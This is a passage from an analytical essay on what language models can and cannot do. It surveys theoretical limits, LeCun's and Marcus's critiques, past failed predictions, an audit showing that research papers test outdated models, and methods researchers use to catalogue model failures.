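The number of steps is also a problem. A million steps is about eight times what Sol can write in one reply, and ten times as much input would need a hundred times as many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal concede that running a large transformer for so many steps is probably impractical. Using a tool takes much less computation. Sol can write a few lines of code to track the ball, and an ordinary processor will run them in a fraction of a second.

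The bound on sequential work therefore limits the bare model only when it has to answer immediately. A tester can approximate this by setting Sol's reasoning effort to none and asking for a one-word answer, but few customers use it that way.

### Problems that no computer can solve

Conversely, Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper shows that if a transformer writes t steps on an input of n tokens, an ordinary computer can reproduce its work in roughly t² + n² steps. A language model therefore cannot solve a problem that no computer can solve, however long it reasons.

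Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D itself, then runs forever if H's answer is that D will stop, and stops if H's answer is that D will run forever. H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

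It follows that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor any later model, with any set of tools, can decide for every program whether it stops. This is about as certain as a claim of inability can be, but it has few practical consequences. Sol might still give the right answer for every program a customer ever shows it. Nobody has found a way for human programmers to decide this for every program either.

Other problems are solvable but probably take too long. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find out whether all the logical conditions in a list can be true together. For every known method, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the length of the list. If P and NP differ, as nearly all experts believe, no method is fast in all cases. This limit also applies to every computer, but software engineers can work despite it because many of the cases they meet are easy.

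### Is hallucination inevitable?

A model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli argued that no language model can avoid this entirely. Their proof is much like Turing's. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 1's or model 2's answer, and so on. Each model is then wrong about every question from its own number onwards.

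The proof is valid, but its questions come from an imaginary world whose facts were chosen to make the models answer incorrectly. It does not show that a model must be wrong about the capital of France. It also counts every output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know."

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, replied that a model can abstain. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never states a falsehood. They agree that a model with only its initial training on text will make errors, especially about arbitrary facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, such a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They think the errors persist partly because most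 benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, which makes guessing the best policy. They propose telling the model how answers will be scored, for example that a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one. Guessing then beats abstaining only if the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

Both results are correct because they concern different claims. No system, including a language model with a search engine, can answer every possible question correctly. A system can avoid false statements if it may decline to answer, but one that declines every question is useless. Neither proof establishes how many true answers a model must give up to avoid most of the false ones, which is the practical question.

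### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, thinks the problem with language models is how they learn. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he argued at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July that they are useful but will not lead to real intelligence. LeCun has a commercial interest in being right. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI, a company that builds a rival kind of system and has $1.03 billion in funding, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

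One of LeCun's arguments compares the amount of data that language models and children take in. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, he estimates that the 20 to 30 trillion tokens of public text on the internet come to about 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes of raw data through the eyes, roughly as much as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

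The arithmetic is correct, but a byte of video is hard to compare with a byte of text, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. LeCun's own designs work by discarding most of the visual detail. Children who are blind from birth also grow up with human-level intelligence. Current frontier models are not limited to text either, since Sol accepts images.

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott once shared part of LeCun's intuition. He writes in *Language models and the ineffable* that he expected models to need physical experience to understand sentences such as "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke." Models trained only on text interpret many such sentences roughly as people do, though less reliably. Trott then asks whether anything could be unlearnable from text in principle. Any test of a text-only model has to put the task into words and accept an answer in words.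 If that is possible, a model could in principle learn the right answers from words too, even if it reaches them differently from people. If some knowledge, such as what a particular pain feels like, cannot be put into words, no written test can show that a model lacks it. Testing the claim that text is not enough therefore requires something besides text, such as a robot.

LeCun argues more specifically that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. In a 2026 interview covered in 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM：無法通往AGI*, a Taiwanese news article, he says that a person about to cross a road simulates what will happen, while a language model repeats patterns from texts about crossing roads. He says that when a model reasons step by step, it compares texts by how much they sound like a good plan, without working out how each action would change the world. The article gives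 the example of a user who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to get there too.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen next in an abstract form. Someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may tip over, but not in which direction or how the light will play on it. LeCun's architecture, JEPA, is supposed to learn to predict that the bottle may tip over and to ignore the other details. One small version, with 15 million weights, succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts to push an object into place, and it planned up to about 50 times faster than existing methods. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that LeCun and Randall Balestriero claimed in October to have shown that a small, well-trained model represents the world better than a language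 model 660 times its size. These results support the view that JEPA is more efficient at some tasks, but they do not show that a language model cannot do them.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are direct evidence against the broad version of LeCun's claim. A model cannot win the private games by repeating descriptions of how to play, because no published text describes them. ARC Prize found that Astra built compact models of the games, with rules for how objects behave. Its notes in one game included the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had earlier tested about 500 members of the public. On 96 per cent of levels, Astra with the Provider Adapter harness needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and on average it needed about half as many. It is hard to see how it could have done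 this without predicting what its actions would do.

LeCun can reply that the games suit language models. He grants that such models do well with a limited number of discrete symbols, but his concern is the physical world, which is continuous and uncertain. ARC Prize notes that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals. The Robocurve experiment, in which Astra stood bottles upright with real robot arms, is a little closer to the conditions he has in mind, but three bottles on a table are much simpler than a busy kitchen. LeCun's argument survives only as a prediction that language models will handle messy physical tasks badly or inefficiently. Experiments can test that prediction, but it does not show that such tasks are impossible for language models.

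LeCun regards web search, programming tools and similar additions as patches that leave the model's way of learning unchanged. He is right, but this matters little to a customer who only needs the work done. His own proposal also combines components. It keeps a language model for conversation, programming and mathematics, and adds a world model for physical prediction and a third component that chooses actions.

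### Marcus on robustness

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, doubts that language models can apply what they have learned outside familiar cases. He has argued for years that AI needs neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a Tufts University study in which robots had to solve the Tower of Hanoi. With three blocks, a neurosymbolic system succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts, and the better of two robot-control models derived from language models succeeded in 34 per cent. With four blocks, which the neurosymbolic system had not seen in training, it succeeded in 78 per cent, while both of the other models failed completely.

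The comparison is good evidence for adding a symbolic planner to a robot of this kind. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, which can write a planning program when they have a tool for running code.

Marcus (2026) posted *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, which he labels very tentative, on the day OpenAI released the model. He calls Astra impressive and accepts reports that it is a genuine advance. He finds it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. But nobody knows how robust that ability is, which he considers the key question. He expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do better where a program can check the answer. As far as he knows, no AI has yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in the bet he made with Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

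Whether Astra vindicates Marcus depends on how OpenAI built it. If its engineers added a separate component for handling symbols, Marcus was right that neural networks needed one. If Astra is an ordinary transformer with more training, it learned to use symbols without the hybrid design he recommended. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to decide. In the Standard harness, at least, some of the symbols are visible in the notes that Astra writes and reads back. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing out steps increases a transformer's computational power in much the same way.

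His remaining doubt concerns reliability, which is a much smaller claim than that language models cannot form such models at all.

### Can a model with fixed weights learn anything lasting?

When developers finish training a model, they normally stop changing its weights. A customer may spend an afternoon teaching Sol the customs of an office, but this doesn't change the weights. The News International reports LeCun's view that this is a basic defect, since language models have no long-term memory and do not learn from new experience. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, compares language models with a person who learns to drive in about 50 hours of practice.

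The claim that a language model cannot retain anything from one conversation to the next is true of the bare model almost by definition, because retraining Sol on a conversation would produce new weights, and most people would call the result a new version. But a harness can save notes and put them into the next conversation, so the claim is false of the whole system in at least one plain sense. Similarly, a computer can store data even though its processor does not change when it runs a new program.

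The harder question is whether notes can replace practice. They work for facts and rules, such as who has to approve an invoice. They may work badly for skills that are hard to put into words, and a model can read only a limited amount of its notes at once. Astra learned each ARC-AGI-3 game from a small number of moves, so learning within a task can be very quick. That does not show that a model can keep learning this way over months of work, and a theorem about fixed weights cannot settle whether it can.

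### From a theorem to a product

A proof about an idealised model applies to a product only if the product meets the proof's assumptions. The TC0 theorem assumes a single pass, a sufficiently long input and a need for exact answers. Sol with a code interpreter does not meet the first assumption when it writes a program, and many real tasks have shorter inputs or do not need exact answers. Theorems about what models can do don't automatically apply to products either. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist for every problem in P, but not that training finds them or that running the required steps would be affordable.

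Some limits, including undecidability and missing information, also apply to the product. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint, gives a simple theorem about missing information. If two situations produce the same input, a system must treat them the same way, however long it reasons. Suppose two patients have identical records and only one has a certain disease. A model asked to diagnose both from their records will on average be right about one of them. To do better, it would need more information, such as a blood test result, and so would a doctor who saw only the records.

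A tool that supplies the missing information removes this limit, but it may not improve the product immediately. Liu gives an artificial example that amounts to guessing whether two coins show different faces. The old system is shown one coin, always answers "the same" and is right half the time. The new system is shown both coins, but with the same amount of computation it can only carry out a rule that always gives the wrong answer. With more computation, it could be right every time. Someone who tested both systems with only the original amount of computation would conclude that the upgrade had made the task impossible.

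## What became of earlier claims that models could not do something?

Few past claims about what AI models cannot do came with a proof. Most rested on failed tests or on a general argument about how models learn, so they can be checked against later models. People mostly remember the claims that failed badly. A fair record should also include claims that have held and predictions of ability that did not come true. The cases below show some of the ways claims of inability fail, but there are too few of them to show how often.

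### An object on a moving table

In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun gave an example, specific enough to check, of something he thought language models would never learn. If you put an object on a table and push the table, everyone knows the object will move too. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, and concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this".

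The first half of this claim became false once the interview was transcribed. The second half never followed from the first, because a model can learn something that no single text explains. For example, many stories mention a waiter carrying glasses on a tray, or coffee that spills when somebody bumps the table. LeCun compared learning from text to Cyc, a project whose staff spent decades writing down common-sense facts in the hope that common sense would emerge. But a language model also learns regularities that nobody deliberately wrote down.

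GPT-3 already had some of this knowledge. When one user questioned it about objects in a room, its answers were right about relative sizes and about two things being unable to occupy the same space, but confused about a cube thrown onto a coffee table. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) says GPT-4, released in March 2023, proved LeCun wrong. GPT-4 is an imperfect counterexample, since it also accepts images and its training data may have included the interview. A cleaner one comes from Sean Trott, who observed that models trained only on text interpret many sentences about colliding objects roughly as people do, though less reliably.

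The improvement came from new models, without any special prompt or tool. LeCun was wrong to say "never" about this kind of question, but answering a question about a table requires much less than the physical common sense he had in mind.

### What ChatGPT got wrong in 2023

*A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023) sorts the chatbot's mistakes into eleven categories, including reasoning, factual errors, mathematics, coding and bias. The archive was meant to help researchers improve later models, and it does not claim that the failures are permanent. A reader could still easily conclude from the failed mathematics questions that ChatGPT cannot do mathematics.

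That second sentence is hard to check because OpenAI keeps changing the model behind ChatGPT. Borji's first version dates from February 2023 and a revised one from April 5. OpenAI released GPT-4 in between, so by April the name "ChatGPT" covered two models of very different strength. But Borji published the questions, so anyone can put them to a newer model.

Earlier claims have held up better in some categories than in others. In mathematics and coding, new models solve problems far harder than anything a casual user would have tried in 2023. Factual errors are still common, and even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall many facts in Calderon and colleagues' tests when they answered without reasoning. The claim that chatbots sometimes state falsehoods has held for more than three years. Bias is a different case because a biased answer does not show that the model was unable to give a fair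 one.

### Wordle, sudoku and facts in reverse

A year after Borji's archive, Krishnan (2024) argued in *What can LLMs never do?* that language models have "incredible intuition but limited intelligence". According to Krishnan, they can answer almost any question that takes a single intuitive pass, but they begin to do the wrong things as a task needs more steps, a problem Krishnan calls goal drift. In small experimental models, adding a connection that carries information from one step to the next helped only a little.

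*Llm Cannot* (2024), a reader's notes on the essay, lists its more specific claims. The essay claimed that language models could not play Wordle, solve sudoku or fill in word grids, the simplest form of crossword. It also claimed that a model trained on "A is B" would not automatically learn that B is A, and that a model could not stop, reason and revisit an earlier answer unless its training data spelled out how, although written reasoning or a second model checking the output could partly make up for this.

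The claim about sudoku was already doubtful for a model with tools. A short program can solve any sudoku, and OpenAI had given paying ChatGPT users a tool for running code in 2023. A similar program can play Wordle by striking out every word that conflicts with the clues. The claim about word grids probably held until September 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI showed o1 completing a small crossword that GPT-4o had got wrong, though OpenAI chose the example, and filling in a grid from clues is slightly different from making one up. Still, o1 completed the crossword without running any code, by trying words and revising them, which also rebuts most of the claim about revisiting earlier answers.

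The claim about reversed facts has lasted better. In the same tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still did worse on reverse questions, although they could pick the right answer from a list.

Goal drift is a matter of degree. The small model that completed a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi needed a voting harness, and the agent that published an iPhone app lost track of its login details along the way. Krishnan was right that long tasks are harder for models than short ones, but "never" didn't allow for models becoming able to manage longer tasks.

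### Two benchmarks that began near zero

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, ordinary language models scored 0 per cent and reasoning models stayed in single figures. The benchmark consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. At least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. By the end of 2025, the company Poetiq had built a harness that raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31 to 54 per cent, at almost forty times the cost per puzzle. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent. New models therefore account for most of the rise, but a better harness also raised an existing model's score.

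Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose even further. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent, or two or three of the 50 problems, so even then it would have been false to say that AI could solve none of them. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, solved more than a third of the problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set of 43 problems, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI. Correcting the errors helped, but about 31 of the original 50 problems had no errors, so most of the improvement must have come from the models.

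Sceptics reply that beating a benchmark does not necessarily show the general ability it was designed to test. The best evidence for this comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which ARC Prize replaced grid puzzles with interactive games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on it, five months after Deep Think's result on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. If that earlier result had shown a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, a flagship model released later should have done much better. The harness partly explains the low score, but even with OpenAI's memory settings Sol scored only 38.3 per cent on the public games.

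Gary Marcus makes a broader version of this reply in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*. He recalls the mistakes he collected in 2019 from GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. LeCun, who disagreed with Marcus at the time, dismissed them as arithmetic errors by a machine that nobody had trained to do arithmetic. Marcus answered that the real problem was the lack of a robust model of how events unfold, and he says he still stands by this completely.

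Marcus's objection has survived partly because he hasn't specified a test for it. GPT-2's particular mistakes have mostly disappeared from newer models, and he accepts that GPT-6 Astra builds symbolic models of the games it plays. The remaining dispute is over the word "robust". Unless that word is defined, the objection will apply to every model that ever makes a mistake. A sceptic could make the claim testable by stating in advance how many unfamiliar situations a model must handle and how often it may fail.

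### Claims that have held and forecasts that failed

Some claims about learning speed have held. In the 2022 interview, LeCun said that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. In a later conversation, *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he repeated this and added that a ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher in one go. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, and robot makers have filmed their machines loading dishwashers, but these systems needed far more practice than a person does. No company has publicly shown a machine that learns either job as quickly as a child or teenager. LeCun used the driving example in the same interview as the table example, so in this case it is unfair to accuse him, as critics sometimes do, of moving on to harder examples whenever a model masters an easier one.

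Marcus says he is also winning his bet with Miles Brundage about ten tasks for AI. The bet runs to the end of 2027.

Forecasts of what AI would soon be able to do have also often failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Hospitals still train radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none by the end of 2020. Computers did reach the level Simon and Newell predicted, about three decades late, and Musk's prediction may also come true late.

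More recently, experts have tended to be too cautious, at least about benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly asks a panel of AI experts for predictions, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is good evidence about experts' benchmark forecasts but weaker evidence about when AI will be able to do a whole job. As Hinton's forecast shows, AI can do one part of a job well, such as reading scans, many years before it can do all of it.

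### How far research papers lag behind the best models

Most readers learn about models' failures from research papers, and many of those papers test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how old those models were. They searched OpenAlex, an index of academic work, for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of the 112,303 candidates, they kept 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. A language model from DeepSeek selected the papers from their titles and abstracts, and the researchers checked its selections against a sample they had labelled themselves.

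To compare models, they used Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from the score of the best model available to the public at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points. That is about 30 per cent more than the lead Claude Opus 4.5 has over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier.

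This figure depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor found testing dates in only 18.4 per cent of the papers whose full text they could read. For the others, they assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, and then tried other assumptions.

| Assumed date of the tests | Median gap in index points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
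| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Date stated in the paper (746 papers) | 3.52 |

The papers that state a date have a gap only a third as large as the headline figure. Perhaps researchers who report the date are more careful about choosing a model. Or most papers may take closer to a year than six months to appear, in which case the researchers were less far behind when they ran their tests. The audit cannot show which explanation is correct. Even if slow publication is the cause, the results are still old by the time people read them.

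The papers also varied widely around the median. About one in six tested the best model available, but in 185 of the 3,868 papers from 2026, the strongest model tested was GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022 and 2023, or an older one. Only 33 of those 185 named the old model, and most of the others wrote just "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor counted an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, so some of these papers may have tested something better. When they instead matched the name to a model by date, the overall median fell only to 9.01.

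The gap grew by about 4 points a year while the best models improved by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in published papers improved at roughly two thirds of the speed of the best models. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, Bin Tareaf and colleagues surveyed 11,628 papers on language models in medicine and also found a widening delay, measured by the age of the newest model each paper names.

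Another of the audit's figures depends more heavily on a single release date. Among 4,014 papers that could have used a stronger model from the same family, the median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. Most of these papers used GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available. The audit compares only models released within 90 days of each other, and it dates these two exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 differs by one day, and using it excludes this pair and lowers the median to 8.54.

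### What the abstracts leave out

A paper that tests an old model does little harm if readers know which model it tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested, and that such wording has become more common each year. Of 1,044 papers that tested a model able to reason before answering, only 23 say in the abstract whether reasoning was switched on, while 21.2 per cent of full texts do. Among full texts on models that can use tools, 5.6 per cent report whether the model had them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers gave every setting that mattered for their model.

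To illustrate how much the omissions could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8 per cent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They then calculate how the score would fall as advantages such as reasoning, a good harness and tools are removed one by one, reaching 9.9 per cent after nine steps. Six of the steps are estimates. The other three come from measured results on that benchmark, but all three also involve a change of model.

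The audit does not show that conclusions drawn from older models are wrong: "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." It did not repeat any of the studies with a newer model, so it cannot show how many conclusions would change. GPT-5.6 might also fail a task that GPT-4o failed. The audit also tested the expectation that papers with negative conclusions had used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no reliable difference. The lag therefore affects both kinds of paper, and one that praises an old model may understate what newer models can do just as much as one that criticises it.

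The audit has other weaknesses. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that their search found only about 60 per cent of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked, and a single index cannot show that a model is unusually good at medicine or law. But the lag remained when they replaced Epoch's index with two other rankings.

### Rewriting "AI fails at diagnosis"

Gringras and Salahshoor describe an invented but typical case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model from 2024, on clinical diagnosis, without worked examples, reasoning, tools or web search. They conclude in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads either one cannot tell how little the researchers tested.

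Their remedy is VERSIO-AI, a checklist of 13 items that authors should report. The table applies the checklist to the invented study, with further details made up.

| Item | What the study would report |
|---|---|
| 1. Exact model version | gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 |
| 2. Provider and means of access | OpenAI's developer interface |
| 3. Dates of the test | March 2–6, 2026 |
| 4. Place in the model family, and reason for choosing it | The small version, chosen for its price |
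| 5. Kind of capability claimed | What a cheap model can do, not the best available |
| 6. Comparison | Twelve family doctors given the same cases |
| 7. Reasoning on or off | Not applicable, since the model has no reasoning mode |
| 8. Reasoning effort | Not applicable |
| 9. Tools and search | None |
| 10. Harness and number of turns | No harness, one message per case |
| 11. Prompting | A request for the most likely diagnosis, without examples |
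| 12. Sampling settings and runs | Temperature 1, five runs per case |
| 13. Match between conclusion and evidence | The conclusion covers only this model and these cases |

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits items 1, 5 or 7, which would take about two sentences to report. However, their separate checklist specification makes items 1 and 3 the grounds for rejection, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. The date seems too important to leave out, given how much of their headline result depends on guessing it.

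With these details, the abstract could read: "In March 2026, GPT-4o mini, without examples, tools or web search, named the correct diagnosis first in 54 per cent of attempts at 300 written cases, compared with 71 per cent for twelve family doctors." These numbers are invented too. Another team could repeat that test, or run the same cases on GPT-5.6 Sol with web search to see whether the result changes.

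The checklist does not cover whether the cases resemble real patients or whether the answer key is right, so a study could meet all 13 requirements and still attribute faults in the test to the model. The rewritten sentence is also a weaker headline than the original, which may be one reason so few abstracts are written that way.

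## How can a model's failures be searched for and catalogued?

Even a well-reported test covers only one set of tasks. To learn what else a model gets wrong, researchers have to collect and sort its failures. Borji did this by hand for ChatGPT in 2023, but models now give millions of answers in tests, too many for people to read, so researchers use other language models to do most of the reading. Some researchers sort the wrong answers from existing benchmarks. Others look for the kinds of task on which a model does badly, or have one model invent tasks that another might fail.

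Researchers look for failure modes, which are recurring kinds of error, because a single wrong answer may be an accident. A failure mode is also more useful for supporting a claim that a model can't do something, since it describes a family of tasks. But a catalogue entry shows only that models failed under that study's conditions, usually with one prompt and little effort to elicit better performance.

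### Sorting the wrong answers that benchmarks produce

A model can fail a reasoning question because it reasons badly, miscalculates, misreads the instructions or breaks a formatting rule, and the score is the same in each case. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for telling these cases apart.

The ErrorMap method gives an analyst model each wrong answer, along with the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. The analyst lists what a correct answer requires and checks the wrong answer against each requirement, quoting the relevant passage. It then gives a short label to the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from that one.

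In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had to find all sets of three positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2,001. The only solution is 10, 10 and 1, in three possible orders. The model found all three orders in its working but gave only one as its final answer. It had also tried 12, 11 and 10 as the largest number without checking 9. The analyst labelled the failure "Incomplete solution set".

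The analyst words its labels freely, so thousands of failures produce a very long list of labels. In the second stage, a model reads a batch of labels and proposes categories, revises them as it reads further batches, and checks the final categories for overlaps. It then assigns each label to one category. Repeating the procedure within a category can produce subcategories.

ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues built by applying this method to 83 models and 35 datasets, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, tables, programming and the use of software tools. They sampled about a tenth of each model's failures on each dataset, or 7,049 in all. The analysis took about 7,200 calls to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and about three hours. It produced 17 categories, of which these were the most common:

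| Category | Share of sampled failures |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |
| Output formatting error | 7.7% |

(Elsewhere the paper puts logical reasoning errors first in a list that is also supposed to be in order of frequency.)

A "missing required element" is something the task asked for and the model left out. This error appeared in 82 of the 83 models and 31 of the 35 datasets, yet Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found hardly any mention of it in earlier research outside work on document retrieval.

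Some of these omissions may be due more to the reference answer than to the model. When asked "what does tasmar contain", GPT-4o named the active ingredient of this Parkinson's drug and explained what it does. It failed because the reference answer also lists 13 inactive ingredients, such as talc. A patient with an allergy might need that list, but many people asking the question would be satisfied with GPT-4o's answer.

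The ranking also depends on the datasets. On three difficult benchmarks of knowledge, science and mathematics, logical reasoning errors made up 35 per cent of the failures, computation errors 22 per cent and missing elements only 8 per cent. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues estimate that about 44 per cent of the failures on these benchmarks had little to do with reasoning, which the benchmarks are meant to test. But half of those failures were computation errors, and many mathematicians would count careful calculation as part of reasoning.

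Developers can use the same categories to compare two versions of a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, made far fewer computation errors than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same tests, so a customer whose work involves no calculation might decide that Flash is good enough.

Surveys of published research catalogue the limitations that researchers study. *LLLMs* (Kostikova et al., 2025) used keyword searches and a language model to find 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models, and grouped them by topic. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. This ranking can differ from what models most often get wrong. For example, the most common error in ErrorAtlas is leaving out part of the answer, which few researchers treat as a topic of its own.

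Song, Han and Goodman (2026) cover a narrower field in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They distinguish failures that seem to come from the architecture, failures confined to particular applications, and failures that appear when someone changes a question slightly. This distinction helps with prediction, because a failure caused by the architecture should recur in the next model of the same design. However, many papers in a survey test old models, so a failure that looked fundamental in GPT-4 may have disappeared since.

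### Finding the areas where a model is weak

EvalTree, a method published by Zeng and colleagues in 2025, sorts a benchmark's questions instead of the answers. A language model describes the ability each question requires, and the method groups similar descriptions, then combines those groups into larger ones. This forms a tree in which one branch might lead from mathematics to geometry to calculating volumes. The evaluator calculates the tested model's score for each branch and uses a statistical test to find branches where the score is reliably low, so that two or three unlucky answers do not count as a weakness.

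Suppose a model answers 35 per cent of 100 questions about volumes correctly and 85 per cent of the 900 other questions. Its overall score of 80 per cent hides the problem with volumes. The tree would reveal the problem, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues object that methods of this kind don't explain it. The model might be bad at picturing solids, or it might understand them perfectly well and make mistakes in multiplication.

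*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them. If models A and B fail both a chemistry question and a programming exercise, while models C and D pass both, it groups the two tasks together even if their wording has nothing in common. Saban argues that this pattern reveals a shared weakness better than the subject of the question does.

The method begins with a table with a row for each task, a column for each model, and a pass or fail in each cell. Where a model has no result for a task, Saban fills in that model's average. A clustering program then groups similar rows, giving a little weight to similar task wording, and GPT-5.4 names each group based on five typical tasks. Saban applied this to 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and 18 models. Of these tasks, 1,253 were failed by at least one of four frontier models, and they formed 25 groups, most of which mixed tasks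 from different benchmarks.

Saban tested whether the groups help to diagnose a new model. Saban left out one model at a time, built the groups from the other 17, and then tried to find the missing model's weakest groups with a small sample of tasks. With 50 tasks spread across the groups, the estimated order of weakness had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.81 with the true order, which means that about nine out of ten pairs of groups were in the right order. With 50 random tasks, about two thirds of the pairs were. The advantage disappeared with larger samples, and with 500 tasks, spreading them across the benchmarks worked slightly better than spreading them across the groups.

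A more serious problem with the data is that many of the recorded failures are probably scoring errors. MBPP is a set of mostly basic Python exercises, yet by Saban's count at least one frontier model failed 491 of the 500, and all four apparently failed 453. All four also apparently failed 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-4 scored about 86 per cent in 2023. The four include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which are much stronger than GPT-4, so it is far more likely that the scoring program rejected correct answers than that these models cannot do basic exercises.

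The two benchmarks supply about three quarters of the tasks that Saban grouped. When the method groups MMLU questions with Python exercises, it may therefore have found a shared scoring fault instead of a shared weakness. The diagnosis test would not reveal this, because a scoring fault also produces a consistent pattern, which is just as easy to recover from a sample.

Saban did notice a similar fault in another experiment, which covered 363 conversations and five models. The largest group contained 162 tasks that every model failed, most of them at the greatest conversational depth tested. Another contained 21 tasks that only GPT-5.4 failed, nearly all at the shallowest depth, and Saban suspects that the harness caused those failures. Grouping tasks by which models fail them is a good way to find faults in both tests and models, but a person still has to read the tasks to tell whether the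 test or the model is at fault.

All these methods are limited to the questions in a benchmark. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a model's internals to look for what the benchmark leaves out. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the model's internal activity, breaks that activity into thousands of features. Many of these respond to a recognisable concept, such as politely refusing a request. A feature that is usually active when the model answers wrongly marks a gap in the model, and the benchmark has a gap wherever hardly any of its questions activate a feature.

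The second kind of gap is especially useful because it can direct testers to a subject they forgot. But the method can find only concepts that the autoencoder has picked out. It also needs access to the model's internals, so OpenAI could use it on GPT-5.6 but outsiders could not.

### Having one model invent tasks for another

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) replaces the benchmark with tasks that one model, called the scientist, invents for another, called the subject. The scientist and the subject can be the same model.

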